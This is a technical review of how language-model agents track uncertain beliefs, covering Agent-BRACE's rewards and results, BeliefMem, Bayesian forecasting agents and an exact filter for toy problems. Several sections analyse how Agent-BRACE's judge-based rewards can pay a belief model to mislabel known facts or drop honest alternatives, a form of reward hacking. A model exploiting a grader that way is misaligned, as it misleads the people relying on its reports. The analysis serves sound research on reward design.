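Singh and colleagues train Agent-BRACE's belief model and policy model together on text games. The policy model receives a reward only for winning. The belief model shares that reward and also receives separate rewards for the contents of its list. Some of these separate rewards favour inaccurate labels over accurate ones.

### Two stages of training

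In the first stage, the belief model learns the format by imitating lists of labelled claims that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote for a set of games.

The second stage uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change a model. The two models play games together in batches, and PPO updates both after each batch. The policy model receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

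Singh and colleagues argue that imitation contributed only the format. When the second stage began, the lists already scored about 0.98 for format but only about 0.2 for correctness, which later rose to 0.65. The success reward started at 0.55, so the agent could already win many of the easy training games. That reward later rose to 0.78.

All the training games were of one TextWorld type, Quest, in which the agent has to find and use objects in the right order. These games had two to four rooms and ended after 15 steps. The test games had six to eight rooms and allowed 100 steps.

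### The five rewards

Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, acts as a judge and supplies the counts for the first two of the belief model's rewards:

- **Tracking** measures whether the new list takes in the latest observation. It equals new / (new + missing) × (1 − stale / total). "New" counts the facts in the observation that the list records correctly, "missing" those it omits or gets wrong, and "stale" the old claims that the observation contradicts but the model left unchanged. "Total" is the number of claims in the list.
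- **Correctness** compares the claims with the true state of the game. It equals (correct + 0.5 × partial) / (correct + partial + incorrect), where a "partial" claim is true but has a badly chosen label.
- **Diversity** measures how evenly the claims are spread over the seven labels. If pᵢ is the share of claims with label i, it equals −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Success** is γᵗ if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, where γ is a discount factor and t is the step.
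- **Format** is 0 for a list that breaks the required structure.

The total is

R = format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) / 4

so a badly structured list earns nothing, however accurate it is.

The tracking formula doesn't penalise the model for dropping an old fact that is still true, because "missing" counts only facts in the latest observation. Also, when an observation contains nothing new, the judge's instructions produce a score of 0 whatever the model writes.

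### What the correctness reward favours

The judge is instructed to mark a false claim as incorrect whatever its label. Suppose an agent labels the claim "The garden door is unlocked" as "doubtful", and the door is locked. The agent was right to doubt the claim, but it gets no credit because the claim is false. It would have received full credit for "The garden door is locked: probable".

This rule discourages a model from listing alternatives. Suppose a list has five true, well-labelled claims, and a key is equally likely to be in the kitchen, the pantry or the cellar. The table shows the average correctness reward for different ways of dealing with the key, assuming that the judge accepts the label on any true claim:

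| What the list contains about the key | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| "The key is in the kitchen", a guess | 0.89 |
| One claim for each room, each "possible" | 0.75 |
| One claim for each room that the key is not there | 0.875 |
| "The key is in the kitchen, the pantry or the cellar: confirmed" | 1.00 |

The guess is right a third of the time, so its average reward is (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 5/6 = 0.89. Listing all three rooms always adds one true claim and two false ones, which gives 6/8. The model has one honest way to earn the full reward, shown in the last row, which is to put the alternatives into a single claim. But such a claim can't show that one room is more likely than another.

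The prompt requires a bullet for every object that matters to the goal, so leaving out the key would break its rules. "The location of the key is unknown" would satisfy them. However, the judge is told to give only half credit when a claim is marked "unknown" but the true state contains the answer. Applied literally, this instruction penalises the agent for admitting that it doesn't know information found only in the game's true state.

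The judge also can't check whether a label fits the evidence, because it is given the claims and the true state but not the agent's observations. It therefore can't distinguish a lucky guess from a justified claim. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. They point out that when two answers are equally likely, Agent-BRACE's judge rewards a claim that names only the true one.

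The success reward limits these problems, since a list that omits useful information should lead to fewer wins. But success and correctness have equal weight, so if a list of three rooms reduces correctness by 0.25, it has to raise the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to compensate, leaving diversity aside.

### What the diversity reward favours

The diversity reward is highest when the seven labels appear equally often, even if the agent is certain of everything in the list. It can therefore pay a belief model to mislabel facts it has just seen. The table adds the correctness and diversity rewards for several lists, each with the same five facts, all of which the agent has just observed:

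| List | Correctness | Diversity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts, all "confirmed" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus three rooms for the key, each "possible" | 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| The same five, plus "The location of the key is unknown" at half credit | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Five facts with five different labels, and nothing about the key | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.43 |

The diversity reward encourages the model to mention uncertain things, which offsets some of the pressure to leave them out. But the model gets more reward by assigning varied labels to facts it is sure of. The list in the last row gets the highest reward even though four of its five labels are wrong. This holds even if the judge gives only half credit for each mislabelled fact.

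This may explain the odd labels in the pantry game, where a shelf in plain view was listed as "probable". The average diversity reward rose from about 0.3 to 0.65 during training. Some of that rise could reflect real uncertainty, but the reward doesn't measure how much.

### Rewards based on proper scoring rules

To train models that answer questions, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a proper scoring rule, the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a numerical confidence q, and receives

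reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which leaves p². Since p² increases with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules fail here. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, an honest answer has an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and negative for any uncertain answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A model whose best answer is in that range would earn more by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules with bounded penalties, such as the Brier score.

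They tested the reward on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. The model was Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

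The model in the middle row was wrong 37% of the time, so its score was the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward removed almost all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with this reward had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

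Scoring each claim in a belief list with the Brier score would fix part of Agent-BRACE's problem, because a false claim labelled "doubtful" would score better than one labelled "confirmed". But the belief model would still choose which claims to make. A well-calibrated claim that the key has a 1/3 chance of being in the kitchen has an expected penalty of 0.22, while omitting it has none. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem because their model has to answer the question it receives.

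A developer could do the same for an agent by scoring a fixed set of claims. For the key, a program could take the agent's probability for each of the three rooms and average the three Brier scores:

| Probabilities for kitchen, pantry and cellar | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.22 |

Lower scores are better, so the honest answer does best and the confident guess does worst. Agent-BRACE's correctness reward instead ranks a single guess above a full list of rooms. TextWorld records where every object is, so this score wouldn't need a language model as judge. A fixed set of claims is harder to write when the developer doesn't know in advance what objects the environment contains.

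### Results in text games

Singh and colleagues tested Agent-BRACE on three kinds of game, with 200 games of each kind. Quest games were larger versions of the training games. In Treasure, the agent searches a maze for a named object. In Cooking, it finds a recipe, gathers the ingredients and prepares the meal. The researchers mainly compared Agent-BRACE with a "direct action" agent trained with reinforcement learning, which reads its history and chooses an action without writing a list.

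With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Agent-BRACE won 72.8% of games on average, and the direct-action agent won 58.3%. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%. The next table gives the larger model's results for each kind of game, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Quest | Treasure | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.5% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| Direct action with reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |
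| PABU | 83.0% | 70.7% | 32.5% |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 68.7% |

Agent-BRACE did best on Quest and Treasure but did worse than the direct-action agent on Cooking, where it was no better than the untrained model. It also took longer there, averaging 44.7 steps compared with 31.5. Singh and colleagues report variation between runs of usually under one percentage point. That variation doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 200 games, which gives each success rate a standard error of about 3 points. The 14-point lead over direct action on Quest is clear, but the 7-point deficit on Cooking could partly be chance.

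The wins over other memory systems are weaker evidence. With the 4B model, PABU averaged 62.7% and MEM1 45.0%, both below the untrained model's 65.3%. Jiang and colleagues reported much better results for PABU on other tasks, so the versions tested here may have been poorly suited to the games or the training.

Part of Agent-BRACE's lead could also come from its short prompt, since the direct-action agent's history can exceed the model's context limit in a 100-step game. Any compact memory could avoid this problem, with or without labels.

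Agent-BRACE with the 4B model completed 30.7% of ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 27.9% for direct action with reinforcement learning and 24.3% for the untrained model. These percentages all match whole numbers of successes out of 140 games, which would make the lead over direct action four games. Agent-BRACE also used about twice as many steps. Its success rate is low compared with other work, since Wang and colleagues' three-billion-parameter agent completed about 70% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks even without their check on expectations.

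### How much the labels contribute

Singh and colleagues removed or changed parts of Agent-BRACE to see which ones mattered. The table gives average success across the three kinds of game:

| Version | 3B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Two labels instead of seven | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model frozen, only the policy model trained | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Language-model summariser instead of the belief model | 39.4% | 45.3% |

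The full agent and the summariser differ in both format and training. The full agent's belief model learned from thousands of steps of play, while the summariser didn't learn at all. The paper attributes the large gap between them to the uncertainty labels, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

The frozen belief model is a fairer comparison for the summariser, because neither is trained during reinforcement learning. It beat the summariser by 11.9 points with the smaller model and 11.4 with the larger one. Training the belief model added another 21.5 and 22.6 points, so about two-thirds of the gap that Singh and colleagues attribute to labels comes from training. The remaining third reflects several differences, since the belief model writes separate claims, covers required topics and may have benefited from the imitation stage.

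The best test of the labels themselves is the version with two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown". Its belief model and policy model were both trained, and it kept the list of separate claims. Going from two labels to seven added 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14.0 with the larger one:

| Gain from seven labels instead of two | Quest | Treasure | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 2.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
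| 4B model | 9.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 |

All six differences favour seven labels, but their sizes are uncertain because reinforcement learning can produce different agents from nearly identical settings. When Sin and colleagues trained one of their own agents three times with small changes to the settings, its success rate varied by up to 4 points. A gain of 4.5 points from one comparison is not much larger than that variation, but a gain of 14.0 points is harder to explain by it.

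The two versions may also have had different training incentives. If Singh and colleagues left the diversity reward unchanged, its maximum would be log 2 / log 7, or 0.36, for a list with two labels and 1 for a list with seven.

Comparing the labelled claims with two alternatives would give a clearer answer. One is a list of unlabelled claims written by a belief model with the same training. The other is a free-form summary written by a model also trained with reinforcement learning. Lidayan and colleagues' results suggest that this trained summary would do much better than an untrained one, because training closed most of the gap between their summarising agents and agents with the full history.

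### Removing the judge and the teacher

Further tests with the 4B model removed some of the belief model's rewards or its initial help:

| Version | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| No tracking or correctness reward | 72.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Success reward only | 59.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| No imitation stage or task-specific prompt | 79.0% | 74.0% | 55.0% | 69.3% |

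Removing the two rewards that depend on the judge lowered the average by only 4 points. It hurt performance on Quest and Treasure but raised Cooking from 69.0% to 82.0%, above the direct-action agent's 76.0%. Cooking may have improved because the judge had rewarded lists that suited Quest, the only kind of game used in training, or because the correctness reward had discouraged claims about things the agent hadn't confirmed. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

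Removing the format and diversity rewards as well caused a much larger drop, to 60.8%. Without the format reward, the lists can lose their structure during training, which may explain much of the drop. But with only the success reward, the smaller model's average fell just 1.5 points, to 71.3%, and its Cooking score rose from 58.5% to 63.0%. The case for rewarding accurate beliefs separately therefore depends on the model and the game.

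In the last row, the belief model started without GPT-5.4 mini's examples, and its prompt no longer listed topics such as rooms, exits and objects. Average success fell by 10 points to 69.3%, below the direct-action agent's 74.0% but above the untrained model's 65.3%. Because both changes were made together, the test can't separate their effects. It suggests that a developer who has neither example lists nor a prompt tailored to the environment should expect a smaller benefit from labelled claims.

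### Are the trained labels calibrated?

To measure calibration, Singh and colleagues gave each label a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and used the judge to decide whether each claim was true. In Quest games, the 4B model's Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start to about 0.28 by step 14. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get, although Singh and colleagues describe the later one as "well below" 0.25.

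The improvement during a game also seems to come from a change in what the list contains. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" grew from 21% to 52%. At least 95% of these claims were true, so they add very little to the Brier score. If exactly 95% were true, their average score was 0.05, and the average for all the other claims follows from the totals:

| | Start | Step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all claims | 0.40 | 0.28 |
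| Share of claims labelled "confirmed" | 21% | 52% |
| Implied Brier score, all other claims | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On these figures, the scores for uncertain claims didn't improve. The average score fell because the agent had seen more of the game and could fill more of its list with observed facts. That is useful to the agent, but it isn't evidence that the belief model became better at judging what the agent hadn't seen.

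Much of the error comes from how "unknown" is scored. Claims with this label were true 68% of the time in steps 0 to 4 and 54% of the time in steps 10 to 15. Treating the label as a probability of 0 gives Brier scores of 0.68 and 0.54, while treating it as 50% would give 0.25 in both cases. With that change, the overall score would fall below 0.25 at step 14 if more than about a tenth of the claims had this label, and at the start if more than about a third did.

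Even this correction treats every "unknown" bullet as a claim, although many are open questions. A judge might mark "The location of the cookbook is unknown" as true because the agent doesn't know where the cookbook is, but that verdict doesn't measure the probability of any location. The 68% may include both such cases and ordinary claims. A cleaner test would score open questions separately or check whether the agent had seen the answer.

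Singh and colleagues conclude that the model is underconfident, and argue that this is safer than overconfidence because a hesitant agent keeps exploring. Their data show that claims with weak labels are often true, but the rewards could produce this pattern even if the model isn't cautious. The correctness reward is higher for true claims, and the diversity reward is higher for a mixture of labels, so a model can do well by listing facts it knows and giving some of them weak labels. Hesitation also hurts performance when steps are limited or each one is penalised.

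The strong labels look better. At least 91% of claims labelled "almost certain" and at least 95% of those labelled "confirmed" were true. These labels are easier to get right because both describe things the agent has seen. The judge that measured the labels also supplied the training rewards, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would look more accurate than it was. An exact comparison with TextWorld's own record would avoid this problem.

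### A similar reward in visual puzzles

Sin and colleagues ran the closest test by another team, training three small vision-language models to gather evidence before answering. In one puzzle, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. One of their comparison agents wrote short claims with certainty words and learned from a reward almost identical to Agent-BRACE's. A judge scored how well the claims incorporated new observations and matched the true state, and the reward also included label diversity, the outcome and the format.

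This is a partial replication. The agent kept its history, so it didn't have to rely on its claims as memory. One model both wrote the claims and chose the actions, and there was no imitation stage.

Sin and colleagues' own method uses a simulator that contains the rules of the puzzle and can therefore calculate the exact belief distribution at each step. Suppose the object is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting either cup earns a reward of about 0, and answering "cup 4" earns about −7.4, whether or not the object is there. The agent also writes a line naming the answers it still considers possible, but that line doesn't affect the reward.

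The table gives average success for the three models. HiddenGames contains new examples of the seven training tasks. Training didn't include Pro-Worlds, in which the agent sees a picture through a small moving window, or RoboQuest, which is set in simulated kitchens.

| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, acts directly | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Untrained, writes a belief first | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% |
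| Trained on the outcome only | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the outcome and judged beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| Trained on the exact belief distribution | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

Adding judged beliefs to the outcome reward helped on all three sets, but this comparison overstates the benefit because training on the outcome alone had made the models worse than they were before training. Compared with an untrained model that wrote down a belief before acting, the agent trained with judged beliefs gained 2 points on HiddenGames, nothing on Pro-Worlds and 11 points on RoboQuest.

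It also kept guessing, giving 56% to 83% of its answers, depending on the model, before the evidence was sufficient. The range for agents trained on the exact belief distribution was 44% to 46%. This fits the objection that a judge who sees the truth can reward a lucky guess.

In one test by Sin and colleagues, rewarding only the accuracy of the stated belief did not make the agent more successful. They scored the belief line against the exact distribution. Success on HiddenGames was 24.6%, the same as without training, and it fell on the other two sets. The model had no reward for acting well, so it didn't learn when to stop gathering evidence. Agent-BRACE avoids that failure because its policy model learns from winning. But the result suggests that replacing the judge with a proper scoring rule would be more likely to improve the labels than the agent's success.

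The exact method needs a simulator with known rules and a manageable number of possible states, which rules out most tasks outside games. Without such a simulator, beliefs can be graded against later observations. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) describes ReBel, a system that trains an agent on mismatches between its predicted beliefs and what it later observes, with no judge and no access to the true state. An agent that says the key is probably in the cellar would learn from this only if it later looked there.

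## Words compared with numbers and with an exact filter

An agent can record its uncertainty outside a model's activations without putting it into words. It can attach a number to each stored claim, include a single probability in a written summary, or have a separate program calculate the probabilities. These methods can be more precise than graded labels, but each needs information that an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have.

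### Numbers on rival conclusions

*Belief Memory* presents BeliefMem, a memory system from May 2026 that stores rival conclusions with a number for each. In its example, an agent wrongly concludes that an online service, API X, has failed, when it may only have been limiting requests for a while. If the agent later corrected its entry to "API X is operational", the next brief error could reverse the correction. BeliefMem keeps both "API X has failed" and "API X is limiting requests", which gives the agent a reason to try the service again.

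A language model reads each observation, writes down the conclusions it supports and gives each one a strength Δ between 0 and 1. A new conclusion starts at Δ, or at the nearest limit if Δ is outside the range 0.7 to 0.9. When later evidence supports the same conclusion with strength Δ, the system raises its value from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), but never above 0.99. This rule, called noisy-OR, treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion is false only if every piece fails. Suppose "API X is limiting requests" has a value of 0.70, and an error message supports it with strength 0.6. The new value is 1 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.88. A second message of the same strength would raise it to about 0.95.

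The cut to 0.25 after support for a rival applies however strong the old conclusion was, although the system files the previous value as a dated earlier version. The table applies both rules to the Tiger problem, assuming that the model gives every report a strength of 0.85:

| Latest report | Bayes' rule, "left" | BeliefMem, "left" | BeliefMem, "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.85 | not stored |
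| left | 0.97 | 0.98 | not stored |
| left | 0.995 | 0.99 | not stored |
| right | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| left | 0.995 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The two methods give almost the same results as long as the reports agree. After the first contrary report, BeliefMem gives "right" the higher number, although three of the four reports were "left". BeliefMem's rule suits facts that change, such as a user's address, because the newest information should usually take precedence. It is much less suitable for repeated noisy readings of a fixed fact.

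The same rule should make mistakes easy to correct. One test started with 102 badly wrong entries in BeliefMem's memory and supplied a random mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many entries as a memory that stored one conclusion at a time.

### What the numbers add

The researchers tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that run for up to 35 sessions, and on ALFWorld's household tasks. LoCoMo scores measure the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The table compares BeliefMem with two other memory systems:

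| Memory | LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo with GPT-4o | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 42.9 | 59.9% |
| mem0 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 39.8% |
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 10.0 | 54.0% |
| None | not tested | not tested | 22.4% |

BeliefMem's lead is smaller than it appears in two of the comparisons. mem0 scored 35.2 in the rerun, but its developers reported 41.0 with GPT-4o-mini, much closer to BeliefMem's 42.4. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem's 59.9% success rate comes from a memory built from 1,500 demonstrations, the best of six sizes tested. With 2,000 demonstrations, its success rate was 53.3%, slightly below ReadAgent's. The test had 274 tasks, so each success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

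The ALFWorld result also provides little evidence about tracking a hidden state. The researchers filled the memory with expert demonstrations before testing began, so it holds lessons from other households rather than a record of where objects, such as a knife, are in the current one.

Two reduced versions of BeliefMem separate the value of keeping rival conclusions from the value of showing their numbers:

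| Version | LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| All rivals, without numbers | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| All rivals, with numbers | 42.4 | 59.9% |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from keeping rival conclusions, while on LoCoMo most of it came from the numbers, which help a model choose between conflicting statements. The version with a single conclusion did worse on both tests than mem0, which *Belief Memory* also classes as a system that stores single conclusions. That version is therefore a poor stand-in for ordinary memories, and the gap between it and the full version probably overstates what rivals and numbers add.

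This comparison is between belief statements with numbers and belief statements with no indication of likelihood. Replacing 0.88 and 0.25 with "probable" and "unlikely" would show whether the agent needs the numbers or only their order.

*Belief Memory* describes the stored values as confidence scores, "not calibrated probabilities". The prompt that produces them asks for a field called "prob" without defining it. The system also stores a new conclusion at 0.7 even if the model gave it 0.3. In another test on 211 LoCoMo questions, the true conclusion ended up with the highest value in 88% of cases. This is evidence that the values rank conclusions well, but it doesn't show that conclusions with a value of 0.88 are true 88% of the time.

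### A probability inside a written summary

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web and forecasts the answers to yes-or-no questions. At each step, the model updates a record with four parts:

- a probability that the answer is yes
- a confidence level of low, medium or high
- the main evidence for and against, with sources
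- questions the agent still wants to investigate

For a question about a company's share price, for example, the record included these points: shares generally rise over time, this company's shares had been flat or falling for ten days, and the agent still needed the date of the next earnings report.

Murphy's format has separate fields for likelihood, confidence and evidence, while Agent-BRACE's labels combine all three in one word. Murphy's format takes more text, because each record covers only one question and an agent tracking ten objects in a house would need many records.

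The agent keeps its full message history alongside the record. Murphy also describes a variant, closer to Agent-BRACE, that discards older observations and keeps only the latest record and the newest result, but treats the comparison between the two as exploratory.

The model revises the probability by its own judgment, and Murphy says this is not Bayesian inference in any technical sense. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the probability stayed at 65% for seven steps, then fell to 28% when the agent submitted its answer. Murphy attributes the fall to the model combining two doubts about how the site updates its maps, not to a new search result. A program applying Bayes' rule would not have changed the probability without new evidence. The late change improved the forecast in this run, because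 the site didn't display the name in time. The average forecast over the five runs was 57%.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, removing the record lowered the agent's score by 5.1 points out of 100, more than removing web search did (3.4 points). This score is 100 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome in percentage points, so it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 58 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 70. But the agent without the record also did worse on a logarithmic score that doesn't reward exaggeration (43.3 compared with 54.1), so the record did help in that test.

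In a revision from September 2026, which uses a measure based on the Brier score, the effects are smaller. The record added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but gave no clear gain with GPT-5.4. The benefit of writing down a belief therefore depends on the model, as it did when Lidayan and colleagues asked models to write beliefs while keeping their histories.

These tests remove the whole record, including the evidence and the open questions, so they don't isolate the effect of the probability.

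### Applying Bayes' rule to a model's judgments

Murphy also tested whether a program could do the updating if a language model supplied the strength of the evidence. For each search result, Gemini Flash gave two ratings from 0 to 10. One was how typical the text would be if the answer were yes, and the other was how typical it would be if the answer were no. The program then changed the log odds of "yes" by

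α · log[(r_yes + 0.5) / (r_no + 0.5)]

The factor α is usually below 1, because several articles may repeat the same news and a program that counted each one fully would become too confident. Suppose a search result gets a rating of 8 for yes and 5 for no. With α = 1, the result multiplies the odds of yes by 8.5/5.5, or about 1.55, which raises a probability of 50% to 61%. With α = 0.35, the same result raises it only to 54%.

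Murphy replayed the same search results for 80 questions through each method. The Brier scores below follow from the published figures:

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model revises the probability itself | 0.088 |
| Bayes' rule with ratings, best version | 0.117 |
| The starting probability, with no updates | 0.136 |

The calculation did worse even though Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, which gave it an advantage. When the ratings took no account of earlier evidence, the best α was only 0.05, so the program did best when it gave them almost no weight. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Murphy's agent mostly uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that supplied the ratings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that correct arithmetic makes up for poor inputs. A model may assess a body of evidence reasonably well but be unable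 to weight each piece correctly.

In *BayesAgent*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the language model a larger part in setting up the calculation. Their method uses a probabilistic graphical model, which is a set of variables with links showing which ones directly affect one another. The language model identifies the hidden variables and their links in ordinary language, and numerical Bayesian inference then refines the resulting probabilities. They report better calibration on several reasoning tasks.

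Such a model could record what a list of separate claims leaves out, for example that a key can be in only one of three rooms. An expert also would not have to design it by hand. But the language model could omit a link or invent one, and that mistake would then affect every probability that depends on it.

### An exact filter for the Tiger problem

The Belief-State Engine, which Chattopadhayay and Halder presented in September 2026, does the updating entirely outside the language model. A program of fewer than 400 lines, called a filter, stores the transition and observation probabilities and applies the prediction and correction formulas after every step. The language model receives the resulting probabilities, to four decimal places, and chooses an action. The prompt leaves out the history, so two histories that lead to the same distribution produce the same prompt.

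The experiment tested the design on the Tiger problem with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. One comparison agent saw only the latest report, and another, the text tracker, rewrote its description of its belief at each step. Every episode began with one report and ended when the agent opened a door or after 20 steps.

| Agent | Correct door | Average number of extra listens | Average return, with 95% interval |
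|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Text tracker | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Exact filter | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) |

The first two agents opened a door after the first report in every episode, so they should have been right about 85% of the time. The agent with the filter listened more and got results close to those of the best policy. Starting from one report, waiting for a lead of two takes about 1.7 more listens on average and identifies the correct door 97% of the time.

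The difference in behaviour is clear, but the difference in success is uncertain after only 40 episodes. If the episodes were independent samples, a gap at least as large as 38 to 32 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. In a second run with the same settings, the agent with the filter chose correctly in only 21 of 25 episodes, or 84%. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the filter's interval for average return excludes zero, but the interval in their table includes it.

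The text tracker is also a weak test of beliefs in words. It used no graded labels, and its prompt instead asked for rough percentages, such as "~80% left, ~20% right". Yet its measured belief was exactly 50–50 throughout, possibly because the scoring program assigned equal probabilities whenever it couldn't extract numbers from the text. The tracker's actions can't have come from an even belief, because its successes matched those of an agent that simply followed the report.

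The tracker may also have done less reasoning. Both it and the agent with no belief made one model call per episode, but the tracker used an average of 249 tokens to the other agent's 459, even though the tracker's prompt was longer. The tracker's instructions asked for one line of belief followed by an action. An agent that goes straight from "85% left" to opening a door may have a good belief but fail to compare the rewards.

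Chattopadhayay and Halder planned a more direct test, in which the filter would compute the distribution and the prompt would describe it in ordinary language instead of a table. Any difference in results would come from the wording alone. They did not run it, because the full plan required about 100,000 model calls and exceeded their budget. They also left out four of the six comparison agents, seven of the ten tests that change one part of the system, and a repeat with a second language model.

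### A filter with an incomplete model

The second task was a simulated network of six machines, each equally likely to be vulnerable or secure. This gives 2⁶ = 64 possible states. A scan flags a vulnerable machine 85% of the time and a secure one 10% of the time. The reward is 20 for a successful attack, −5 for a failed one, −0.5 for a scan and −0.1 for waiting.

The language model's prompt gave six probabilities, one for each machine, instead of all 64, so the model read something close to a list of claims with a number on each. This lost no information, because the machines are independent and each scan concerns only one of them.

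| Agent | Average return, with 95% interval | Machines broken into | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | −5.4 (−17.4 to 7.0) | 1.95 | 10.7% |
| Text tracker | 7.9 (−5.2 to 21.1) | 2.45 | 15.8% |
| Exact filter | −2.8 (−16.0 to 10.7) | 2.53 | 13.6% |

The text tracker had the highest average return, but the intervals overlap too much for the test to distinguish the three agents. After different histories that should lead to the same belief, the text tracker's actions were less consistent than those of the agent with the filter. The agent with no belief was the most consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make a good policy.

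All three agents did badly. If an attack always works on a vulnerable machine, an agent could skip scanning, attack each machine once, and then wait. Each attack would earn 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on average, and the plan would earn about 39 after discounting.

One likely reason is that the filter's model doesn't update on the result of an attack. After a failed attack on an unscanned machine, the filter still gives a 50% chance that the machine is vulnerable. The design also hides the history from the language model, so attacking the same machine again still appears to be worth 7.5. The low success rates fit this explanation, since first attacks on machines chosen at random should succeed about half the time.

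The filter's arithmetic was exact, but its model left out evidence the agent needed. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the filter's model is wrong. Hiding the history makes such errors harder to notice, because the language model has nothing to check the probabilities against.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
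| Exact filter | All possible states, and the probabilities of transitions and observations | A wrong model produces precise but wrong probabilities |
| Numbers on rival conclusions | The rivals, and a reliable way to extract the strength of evidence | The numbers rank conclusions but don't measure their probability |
| Probability in a written summary | A definite question, and a model that weighs evidence well | The probability changes without new evidence, or fails to change with it |
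| Claims with graded words | Words that the belief model and policy model use in the same way | Small changes in probability disappear |

An exact filter is the best choice when its requirements hold, as in the Tiger problem. A developer can relax some of these requirements. A particle filter represents the distribution by a sample of possible states, so the program doesn't have to list them all. If the transition or observation probabilities are uncertain, the program can treat them as part of the hidden state, but this makes the calculation much larger. A developer can also learn the model from data, but the agent's beliefs will then be only as accurate as the learned model.

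An agent exploring an unfamiliar house usually lacks the list of states and the probabilities that an exact filter needs. It also cannot reliably decide whether a muddy footprint supports "someone went to the cellar" with strength 0.3 or 0.6. It can still write "There is a cellar: possible" and revise the label when it finds the stairs.

A model that can write "probable" can also write "75%", so the case for words here isn't that they are easier to produce. Wang and Zhang found percentages slightly better calibrated than phrases. Even rough numbers let a program check that the probabilities of rival claims add up to 100%, and they can avoid the stalling that coarse labels cause.

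However, labels that describe the evidence are easier to check, and a figure such as 0.88 looks like a measurement even when it is a model's guess.

An agent can use both in the same memory. Suppose a software fault is equally likely to be fixed or still present, and an unfixed fault makes a test fail in 10% of runs. After 30 runs without a failure, a program can calculate the probability that the fault remains:

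0.9³⁰ / (1 + 0.9³⁰) ≈ 0.04

The agent could store this figure along with the number of runs, and use a word for a claim whose probability it can't calculate, such as "The fault was in the caching code: probable".
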